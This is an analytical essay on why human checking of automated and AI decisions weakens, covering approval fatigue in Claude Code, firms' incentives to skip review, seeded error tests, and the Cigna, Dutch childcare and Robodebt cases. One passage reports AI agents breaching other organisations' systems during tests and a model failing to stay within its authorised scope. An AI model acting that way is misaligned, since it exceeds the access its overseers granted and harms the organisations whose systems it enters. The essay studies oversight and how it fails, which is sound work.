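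Whether an aid helps overall depends partly on how much harm its failures do. Skitka's students gained 11 correct responses from the aid and lost six, so they were better off with it unless an error on one of its failures did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary error. That aid failed at 12 events in 100. If it had failed at only one in 1,000, and students had handled each failure just as badly, an error on a failure would have had to do about 250 times as much harm as an ordinary error before the aid left them worse off. Most of the heat-pump maker's decisions would not reach that threshold, but some could, because an order for $60,000 of compressors is worth 1,200 times as much as one for $50 of screws.

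### How far premise 3 holds

Premise 3, that the people who still check these systems miss failures, is well supported in a modest form. Miss rates in the experiments ranged from 30% for rare targets to 65% for wrong instructions, although people could have caught nearly all of these under easier conditions. Several mechanisms cause such misses, so removing one would leave the others.

Most of the numbers come from simulated cockpits and picture searches, often with students who had used the equipment for only a few hours and had nothing at stake. The findings on pilots and radiologists, and the crash in Tempe, make it unlikely that the effect occurs only in the laboratory. The evidence from work with current AI is weaker. The colonoscopy study concerns software that marks images, and much of what Mitchell and colleagues report about agents comes from users' self-reports. The 65% figure is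 therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of an agent's mistakes that a purchasing supervisor would miss. A firm could measure its own share by planting known errors among real orders.

Skitka's aided students still noticed more than half of the events that the aid failed to announce, and participants who had only the aircraft's systems to watch did very well. These results therefore do not support the stronger premise that people who check reliable systems catch almost nothing. An employer controls many of the conditions that affect how many failures a supervisor notices. It can give her one job instead of three, let her make some of the decisions herself, and tell her which failures would be expensive. These measures all use working time that the automation was supposed to save.

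## The pressures that reduce human checking

Premise 2 is that competition rewards firms that spend less working time on checking. This needs evidence, because a firm can also lose money when a bad decision gets through.

### When a check costs more than the work

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models two costs. The cost of automating a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so it falls as computers improve. The cost of verifying the result is w × t / S, where w is an expert's wage, t is the time it takes to find out whether the result is good, and S is the expert's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to fail. The model counts the whole wait as a cost because whoever approved the investment is responsible for it in the meantime.

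In this model, firms automate a task when a machine can do it for less than the human wage. They can afford to verify the result if that costs less than B, the most they will pay for safety. More computing power makes more tasks cheap to automate, but it does not shorten the wait or add to anyone's experience, so a growing number of these tasks remain too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues call this the "runaway risk zone".

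At the heat-pump maker, a careful check costs $5 of a supervisor's time. If the agent's cost per order falls from 20 cents to 10, the check's share of the total cost rises from 96% to 98%.

Suppose a check costs $5, one decision in 1,000 is wrong, and a careful check catches 80% of the wrong ones. Checking then pays only when an average error costs more than $6,250. If the firm bears just a quarter of the damage, because customers or suppliers bear the rest, the threshold for the firm rises to $25,000. It will then skip checks when an average error costs between $6,250 and $25,000, although those checks would save more than they cost overall. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the bad output looks like good output until the damage appears.

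If the system improves until only one decision in 10,000 is wrong, the threshold rises from $6,250 to $62,500, so even a firm that bears all the damage has less reason to check.

### Which parts are assumptions

The paper proves four propositions, but several follow almost directly from what it assumes. In the model, automation eventually reaches every task because the cost formula divides by computing power, which can grow without limit. The model takes as given wages, the checking budget and how computing power changes over time. Its core version also assumes firms use agents for every task agents can do more cheaply than people, including tasks the firms cannot afford to check.

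The claim that skipping verification is profitable therefore needs a separate argument, which the paper sketches in a footnote. Each firm pays the full cost of its own checking, bears only part of the harm from unchecked work, and benefits from safety knowledge that other firms produce, so firms check less than would be best for everyone. This result depends on how much of the harm firms escape, which the paper does not measure.

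The basic formula also leaves out software that checks other software, which Catalini and colleagues consider separately. They warn that an AI checker may share the agent's blind spots, as Anthropic's two shopkeeping agents did. More work would then count as verified, but the same errors would still be missed. The model's large penalty for shared errors is another assumption.

### Fewer beginners, fewer experts

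The model also has a slower mechanism, the "missing junior loop". People gain experience by doing routine work or practising in simulations, and they lose it at a constant rate. In the simplest version, experience settles at the amount of work and practice divided by the rate of loss. If automation halves that amount and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves too, and the $5 check costs $10. At a loss of 10% a year, half of that decline happens in about seven years. A firm that stopped hiring beginners would save their wages immediately and see little effect on its checking for some time. It could also hope to hire experts trained by its rivals.

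The experts who remain may speed up their own replacement, because their corrections become training data for the next agent. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse".

The model assumes that automation reduces people's routine work, but the paper cites some evidence for this. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in relative terms in occupations exposed to AI, mainly where AI replaced work rather than assisting with it. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, puts employment in the most exposed jobs at 19% below that of peers. These figures do not measure anyone's ability to check AI systems.

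The paper's treatment of wages poses a problem for this mechanism. One extension assumes that experts' pay rises faster than their experience, so verification costs more when more experienced people do it. Taken literally, this means a loss of experience would make verification cheaper, but the missing junior loop requires it to become more expensive. Scarcity might raise the remaining experts' pay and restore the original conclusion, but the core model cannot show this because it holds wages fixed.

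### Two firms and a temptation

A game with two firms shows how competition could reduce checking even if both understand the risk. Suppose each heat-pump maker earns 10, in millions of dollars a year, when both check properly. If one stops, it saves wages, delivers faster and takes customers from the other. If both stop, neither gains customers, and their failures cost more than they save. With invented but plausible numbers, a firm's earnings are:

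| | Rival checks | Rival stops |
|---|---:|---:|
| Firm checks | 10 | 6 |
| Firm stops | 13 | 8 |

A firm that stops checking earns 13 instead of 10 if its rival keeps checking, and 8 instead of 6 if its rival also stops. Each firm therefore earns more by stopping, whatever its rival does. Both end up with 8, although they would each have earned 10 if both had kept checking. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

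If a court or regulator imposes a charge of 4 on any firm that stops checking, stopping earns 9 against a rival that checks and 4 against one that has stopped. Checking still earns 10 and 6 in the same two cases, so both firms check and neither pays the charge.

If the charge is below 2, a firm would still do better to stop checking, whatever its rival does. Between 2 and 3, each firm would do better by doing the opposite of its rival. Checking is the better choice whatever the rival does only if the charge is above 3. Firms will also consider their chance of escaping the charge. If only one in ten firms that stop checking ever pays, the payment has to be 40 to have the same effect as a certain charge of 4. That is more than three times what a firm earns in its best year, so the firm might go bankrupt before paying.

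Rivals might also keep checking without a law that requires it, because they compete year after year. Suppose each firm checks until the other stops, and then stops for good. The firm that stops first gains 3 in that year and loses 2 in every later year, so it gains nothing overall by stopping if it values next year's profit at 60% or more of this year's. But this works only if each firm can tell when the other has stopped, which is hard because a careful approval looks much like a careless one from outside.

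The game assumes that a firm wins customers by stopping its checks. If customers found out and some left, a firm that stopped while its rival checked might earn 9 instead of 13. Each firm would then do what it expected the other to do. Whether real firms gain by stopping while their rivals check is an empirical question.

### When intervention lowers performance

Some evidence suggests that removing people can raise profits even before counting the wages saved. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a car parts retailer where merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions. Overall, the overrides significantly reduced profitability. The merchants did worse than the tool on mature and declining products but better on products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because the tool had less historical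 data on those products.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test covered skills and personality, and an algorithm turned the answers into a colour-coded recommendation, with green for the most promising applicants (Carrier Management, 2015). New employees stayed about 15% longer after the firms introduced the test. Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often hired against the recommendations made worse hires on average.

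The hiring study did not randomly assign managers to overrule the test, and it measured the quality of hires by how long they stayed, so a good employee who soon left for a better job would count as a bad hire. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that managers overrule software mainly because they have information the software lacks.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to lower performance when the AI alone was better than the person alone, and to raise it when the person was better.

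Together these studies give firms a reason to remove people from some routine decisions, whatever their rivals do. They also suggest a more limited use of human judgement. For instance, the car-parts retailer could let merchants override the tool only on growing products.

### Why averages say little about disasters

Pricing software has occasionally made errors that a shop assistant would have noticed. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall a textbook priced at $23 million and a software fault that priced thousands of products at £0.01, with losses of up to £100,000 for many small sellers.

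An average can easily miss such failures. Suppose managers who review prices lose $3 per price through unnecessary changes, but also prevent one $100,000 disaster in every 10,000 prices. Preventing the disasters is worth $10 per price, so the reviews gain $7 per price overall. But an experiment with 1,000 prices has about a 90% chance of containing no disaster, in which case its average would show a loss of $3 per price.

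The possibility of a disaster doesn't always make human review worthwhile. If the managers caught only one disaster in five, the reviews would lose $1 per price. A rule that held back any price outside a fixed range would also have stopped both of the real failures, without anyone reading the ordinary prices. Human review is most useful against disasters that nobody has thought to write a rule for, and ordinary performance data contain the least information about those.

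### Approving out of habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably safe, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that users engage more with a few large questions than with hundreds of small ones. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because people reject plans for being clumsy as well as dangerous.

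Users bypassed permission checks from the start in a quarter of interactive sessions, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command.

Anthropic also commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, software that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 89% of the same commands.

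The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so keeping the human check alongside the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only about 5% of those it missed. People and software can evidently share some blind spots, so the warning by Catalini and colleagues applies to more than AI checking AI.

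Anthropic had a commercial interest in these results, since it published them to explain why the classifier would replace most approval requests by default from August. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. It also reports that business users who adopted the automatic mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes. These users may have been more productive anyway, but that figure makes it hard for a manager to insist on the old approvals.

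Users who approve an agent's actions automatically may still oversee it. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. A summary on jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki, says the rate rose from 5% to about 9%. These users seem to be moving from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop), which may be sensible if they notice the right moments to interrupt.

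### Three times as much code

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double its engineers' productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

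The company eventually reached its goal. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and handled much of the extra load by approving more without comment.

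People were reviewing more than before, but the number of pull requests grew faster. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Most of the code could therefore go through without a human comment even if reviewers were as diligent as before.

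The thinner review did not obviously lower quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss some defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The old reviews may have caught little, the automated ones may have replaced them well, or the damage may take longer to appear.

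The study covers one company, which was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on what its engineers could spend on the tools. It shows how a target can reduce checking without anyone deciding to check less, because the company set a target for merged changes but no similar target for the depth of review. It does not show that pressure from competitors forced the company to act this way.

Some large technology companies now argue against relying on human approval. Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, did so in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He compared people who approve an agent's actions to hospital nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but gradually stop after weeks of false ones. Amazon prefers to give each agent its own identity, limit what it may do,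 and hold the person who deployed it responsible for any damage.

Brandwine offered no measurements, but the result of Anthropic's test is consistent with his view. His alternative gives people a reason to be careful when they set up an agent, but holding them responsible afterwards does not stop a harmful command. He also said Amazon weighs the danger of untested software against "the risk of falling behind", which is the temptation firms face in the two-firm game.

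### What pushes back

Liability and reputation probably protect human checks on production better than checks on allocation. Liability works best when someone can trace the harm and the firm can afford to pay for it. A customer with a leaking heat pump knows who made it, but a hospital that waits three extra weeks because software ranked it below a wholesaler may never learn the reason. Without that information, the hospital has nobody to sue and nothing to complain about publicly.

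Insurance can turn a rare loss into a regular cost that managers notice. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, so its customers had to keep them safe. Catalini and colleagues expect something similar for AI if the law makes firms pay for failures. Software companies would sell results with a guarantee, and those that verified their agents' work cheaply could offer better terms.

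An insurer can do this only if it knows which firms check. If it charged both firms 4 whether or not they checked, every figure in the table would fall by 4 and each firm would still gain by stopping its checks. Insurers also need records of past losses to set a price, and rare failures of new systems leave few records.

An accident can lead a company to restore checks it had removed. After the crash in Tempe, Uber took its test cars off public roads for about nine months, then put the second operator back. But the prospect of a large loss does not always make a firm careful. Knight Capital's owners bore most of its $460 million loss, and a competitor bought the company the following year. Knight had a strong financial reason to check its software beforehand, but it had not recognised the danger.

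### Laboratories that paused

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This fits the game well, because a company loses less by pausing when no rival is close enough to take its customers.

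Several incidents followed that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had later shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

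These pauses count against the strongest version of premise 2, in which competition prevents any company from slowing down. Both companies gave up valuable time while competing with each other. But they acted after their systems had caused harm, and the summer pauses lasted only weeks. Within a week of restarting its largest training run, OpenAI began releasing another model, GPT-6 Astra. The pauses also concerned training and testing, so they are weak evidence of whether an ordinary firm would keep paying people to check purchase orders.

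In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to coordinate its pace. A company would want such coordination if it found slowing down alone too expensive, but it might also want it because it thought the whole industry was moving too fast.

### How far premise 2 holds

Premise 2 is probably true where checking slows the work and most of the harm from skipping it falls on others or appears much later. Many allocation decisions seem closer to this case. The premise is weaker where failures are quick, traceable and expensive for the firm itself, which is closer to the situation with a factory robot that might injure a worker.

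The evidence that human review declines as AI output grows is fairly strong for software, where researchers can count approvals and comments. The evidence that competition causes this decline is weaker. None of these studies compares similar firms to see whether those that check less earn more. The experiment on car parts measured profit, but it tested the effect of letting merchants change decisions. That differs from checking, because a supervisor can check thousands of decisions and change very few.

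Firms may also replace human checks with automated checks that work better. In Anthropic's test, replacing the testers with the classifier would have cut the number of dangerous commands that got through from 910 to 116. A firm that made this change could honestly claim to be safer, but fewer of its people would regularly look at what its agents were doing.

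## How to tell real review from a formality, and what a formality does

When a decision is right, a careful reviewer and a careless one both approve it and leave the same signature in the log. They act differently only when a decision is wrong, so recognising nominal oversight requires asking whether the reviewer would have stopped the decision if it had been wrong.

A single decision usually can't show whether review is real, but over many decisions we can measure the catch rate, the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer stops. The catch rate isn't enough on its own, because a supervisor who rejected every order would have a perfect one without judging anything. Her false-alarm rate, the share of sound decisions she stops, also has to be lower than her catch rate. If she stops 10% of the bad orders and 10% of the good ones, she does no better than someone who stops 10% of orders at random.

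Answering the question also requires someone to be able to say which decisions are wrong. Anyone would agree that an order based on a sales file loaded twice is wrong, but two careful reviewers might disagree about whether it is wrong to supply a wholesaler before a hospital.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

Managers tend to look at the override rate because software records it automatically. Suppose 0.1% of the heat-pump maker's 20,000 daily decisions are wrong, and a reviewer has time to examine all of them. If she makes no mistakes, she overrides 20 and approves 99.9%, which looks like rubber-stamping. A bored reviewer who rejects 20 decisions at random has the same override rate but stops a wrong decision only about once every 50 days.

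If e is the share of decisions that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the override rate is e × c + (1 − e) × f. When e = 0.001, a perfect reviewer (c = 1, f = 0) and a bored one (c = f = 0.001) both override 0.1% of decisions, so the override rate alone cannot distinguish them.

A high override rate is no better evidence of good review. The merchants at the car parts retailer changed many of the software's decisions, and on the whole their changes lowered profits.

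### Planting known errors

A seeded error test measures the catch rate directly. The heat-pump maker would write 50 faulty orders of the kinds it fears, such as orders with a doubled quantity or a nonexistent supplier. It would mix them with the real orders, on the same screens, without telling the supervisors which were fake. It would also need to block any planted order that a supervisor approved, to avoid buying the goods.

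If a supervisor stops 5 of the 50, her catch rate is about 10%. With so few faults, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. Even at 22%, she would let through nearly 16 of the day's 20 wrong decisions. The firm should also check how many ordinary orders she rejected, in case she was rejecting one order in ten regardless of what it contained.

The measured catch rate depends heavily on where the firm plants the faults. If the firm plants them only among the 320 decisions a day that its supervisors can check carefully, it might find a catch rate of 80%. If it scatters them among all 20,000 decisions and the supervisors pick which ones to check at random, they will catch about 1.3%. Both figures would be accurate, but only the lower one measures the firm's oversight as a whole.

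For years, airport software has inserted images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then shown the screener whether he caught them. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands used the same idea.

The method can overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because people find a larger share of errors when errors are common. Planting 50 faults in one day would raise the day's total from 20 to 70, so planting two a day for 25 days would distort the result less. The test also covers only the faults its designers thought of, and it is of little use where people disagree about which decisions are wrong.

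### Four warning signs

Outsiders can rarely plant errors in a company's work, so they have to judge its review process by the conditions its reviewers work under. Four conditions make a low catch rate likely.

The easiest sign of a formality to check is too little review time. If the relevant file takes three minutes to read and the reviewer approves it in two seconds, she has not read it. A long review time is weaker evidence of care, since she may have been answering email.

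Review can also become a formality when the reviewer lacks independent information. A supervisor who sees only the system's own summary can notice contradictions in it, but not that the system started from false data. More time would not help her unless she could also check another source, such as the sales file.

A reviewer may also lack the authority to refuse, or may be unsafe if she does. Many of these pressures are mild. If rejecting requires a written explanation and approving takes one click, a tired reviewer has a reason to approve even when nobody has told her to.

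Finally, a reviewer may face no consequences when she approves an error. If nobody traces a bad order back to her, she never learns that she missed something. If her manager counts only the cases she clears, slowing down also makes her look less productive.

Any one of these can make review a formality, but none of them proves that it is one. Review can also be poor when none of them is present, because people with time and authority can still follow a wrong output out of automation bias.

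### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the code for a test with the code for the patient's diagnosis, and Cigna pays if the pair is on an approved list. If it isn't, a company doctor, called a medical director, signs the denial.

In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that these doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed. Former employees said that the doctors never opened the patients' files, and one said that it took only 10 seconds to process 50 claims at a time.

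If these accounts are right, at least three of the warning signs were present. The doctors had almost no time, saw no patient records, and received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared cases. The reporting includes less about what would have happened to a doctor who refused.

The process also made small claims worth denying. An ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reading the file, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. Under the process, a denial cost almost nothing. In 2014 the company estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would let it deny 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 a claim, less than an ordinary denial could cost.

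Cigna disputes much of this. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple way to speed up payments and said that it used neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. In a longer reply, Cigna says that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, runs only after patients have been treated, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it examines. It adds that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and that the savings go to the employers and other clients who fund the plans. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company says that a physician individually reviews each claim without a match and receives no more than 50 at a time.

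Some of these points are substantial. Denying a $350 blood test is less serious than denying an operation, and the rules may well be medically sound for most patients. But the 94% measures how often the software found a match. To tell whether the doctors were reviewing anything, we would need to know how often they decided to pay a claim the software hadn't matched. Cigna could find out by planting 50 claims whose codes didn't match but whose files plainly justified the test. A doctor could identify these claims only by opening the files.

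Patients have sued Cigna. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge held that Cigna's reading, which would let an algorithm decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button", conflicted with the plain language of the plan. He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

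At that stage a court assumes that most of the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. The judge also found that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, and he dismissed part of the case. In its answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). At that point the court had not yet decided whether the patients could sue as a class.

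### The Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards that they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used software that scored applications for risk, partly on whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and sent those with the highest scores to an official. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official received no explanation of the score. The official could demand documents from the family but could not tell whether the score came from something suspicious or only from the applicant's foreign citizenship.

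Parents who had made small mistakes, such as leaving out a signature or not paying their full share of the fees, could have to repay a whole year's benefit, and many ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The software was only part of the cause. Officials also pursued fraud by investigating everyone who used a particular childcare agency. The demands for full repayment came from a strict reading of the law that the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. A more attentive official would have applied the same reading. If the authority had tested its staff by planting errors, and had defined an error as a breach of its own rules, the staff might have scored well while ruining families, because the test would not have checked whether the rules were right.

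### Robodebt

The Australian government removed most of the human checking outright. Its welfare agency had long compared the incomes people reported while on benefits with their tax records. When the two disagreed, an official would look into the case and could ask the employer for payslips. Under a scheme that began in 2015, now known as Robodebt, software took over most of this work.

Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only an annual total, so the software divided the total evenly. Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose the job, and truthfully report no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the person would appear to have concealed that amount in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

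The agency wrote to people and asked them to explain the difference. If they did not reply, or could not find old payslips, it used the average and demanded repayment. This shifted the checking from officials to the people who received the letters. Officials had sometimes used averages before, but they had handled about 20,000 cases a year. At its height, the new scheme sent about that many letters a week. The government abandoned the method in 2019, and it later emerged in court that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

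An official with the payslips in front of her would have seen the mistake in a case like the one above. Even one who did not look closely would have limited the damage, because she could not have processed 20,000 cases a week.

### Whether reviewers make outcomes fairer

These three cases became public because they went badly, so they cannot show how often review fails. Two studies measured what reviewers did in many ordinary choices, and their findings differ.

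Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the online experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had already done a task, either adding up numbers or deciding how much of a loan to return. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

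About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them its preferences.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not stop the generic AI from discriminating. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. Germans and Italians each tended to prefer people of their own nationality.

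The participants could refuse the AI's recommendations, and they saw the same facts about each applicant as the AI did. But they had no financial reason to correct the discrimination. The generic AI also predicted more accurately, at about 91% against 85% for the fair one, although the researchers did not test either on fresh data. Participants who followed it may have been trying to earn more rather than being inattentive. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving people in this role data on their own performance and possible biases, which would add some of the missing consequences.

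The other study, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), examined 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates. The recruiter could look through them or skip them, and then search the CV database by hand.

Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men, so a ratio of 1 means parity. They looked at the vacancies where recruiters had consulted the list:

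| Candidates | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---:|
| Top recommendations, contacted automatically (hypothetical) | 0.710 |
| Chosen by recruiters from the list | 0.791 |
| Found by recruiters' own searches afterwards | 0.876 |
| All those contacted | 0.854 |

The recruiters roughly halved the software's distance from parity. They also came closer to parity than in the vacancies where they skipped the list and searched only by hand (a ratio of 0.813).

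That last comparison is weak, because recruiters chose when to use the list and may have skipped it for certain kinds of jobs. Parity also doesn't show that the recruiters chose the right candidates, and Jobindex does not know whom the employers hired. One of the two researchers works for the company. But the comparison between the software's top choices and the recruiters' choices covers the same vacancies, so it is decent evidence that human review can improve an outcome.

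Working conditions may explain some of the difference between the studies. Jobindex recruiters viewed an average of 106 CVs for each vacancy and could search for people the software had not suggested, while participants in the European experiment could only pick one of two applicants. Jobindex also hid names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, so they had less opportunity to act on a preference for men. Neither study tested these explanations.

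### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who stops few errors can still be useful to the organisation that employs her. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the moral and legal blame, even if they had little control over the failure. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

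The crash in Tempe fits this description fairly well. The NTSB blamed Uber's management as well as the operator, but prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking at her phone. Elish's point is about how the blame was divided. A company that expects its operators to take most of the blame has less reason to design a system they can supervise.

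Blame does not always fall on the nearest person. The patients in California sued Cigna, not the doctors who signed the denials, and the Dutch scandal brought down a government. Robodebt had few reviewers to blame, and a royal commission directed its harshest criticism at ministers and senior officials. Elish worked from case histories, which can show how the mechanism works but not how common it is.

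### Reassurance and permission

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, describe another use. They compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company makes a product sound better for the environment than it is. People can use the phrase to imply safety without saying what the person in the loop sees, when she can intervene or whether it makes any difference. They suggest asking what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it. If she has no evident effect, they write, the phrase is probably humanwashing.

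Their essay does not measure whether the phrase reassures anyone, and their wish to drop the loop metaphor for most decision systems seems to go too far. Baum and Laux give "in" and "on" precise meanings by distinguishing a gate from a switch. But few companies define the terms that carefully in their publicity, so the suspicion is reasonable.

Ben Green makes the more serious charge in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. He argues that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot. The policies therefore create a loophole. When critics object to an algorithm with known flaws, an agency can appear to answer them by promising that an official will review every decision, and then put the algorithm into use.

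A weak check can then do more harm than no check. Suppose an algorithm would make 100 wrong decisions a month, and a regulator would forbid it to run alone but permits it with a reviewer who catches 10% of the errors. Each month, 90 people still receive a wrong decision. Whether this is worse than before depends on what the algorithm replaced. If officials working by hand made 40 wrong decisions a month, adding the reviewer has led to 50 more. If they made 120, permitting the algorithm was an improvement, even though the regulator permitted it for a bad reason.

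Green's argument also requires that somebody would have refused the system without the reviewer. Robodebt is a counterexample, since the government removed most of the human checks and still ran the scheme for about four years. The argument is stronger where a contract or a law requires a human decision. Cigna's plans promised a decision by a medical director, so according to the patients, the company could not have run PxDx without a doctor to sign off. Green would let agencies rely on reviewers only after showing that those reviewers catch errors, and a seeded error test is an obvious way to show it.

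### What a weak check is still good for

The reviewer may still be worth keeping. Even a poor check might deter misuse, leave a record and preserve a right of appeal, and it often costs little.

Deterrence works well when the danger is a dishonest person. An employee who diverts stock through the purchasing system, and faces a 10% chance of discovery each time, has about an 88% chance of being caught at least once in 20 attempts. Deterrence has no effect on a mistake such as loading a sales file twice, but the same arithmetic applies to a fault that keeps recurring. A supervisor who catches one case in ten will probably find the fault within a few weeks, and if somebody then looks for the cause, the firm can correct the rest. This works only if she can see the fault. Doctors who never open the file will miss an unjustified denial no matter how many of them review it.

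The reporters exposed Cigna partly through company spreadsheets that listed how many PxDx cases each medical director had handled. But software could log the same information without anyone pretending to review the cases. A record of review can also mislead. When Cigna denied a Maryland patient, Nick van Terheyden, coverage for a vitamin D test, the letter carried a doctor's signature but didn't show how long she had spent on his claim.

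Van Terheyden, who is a doctor, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on the grounds that his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer ruled that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid the $350.

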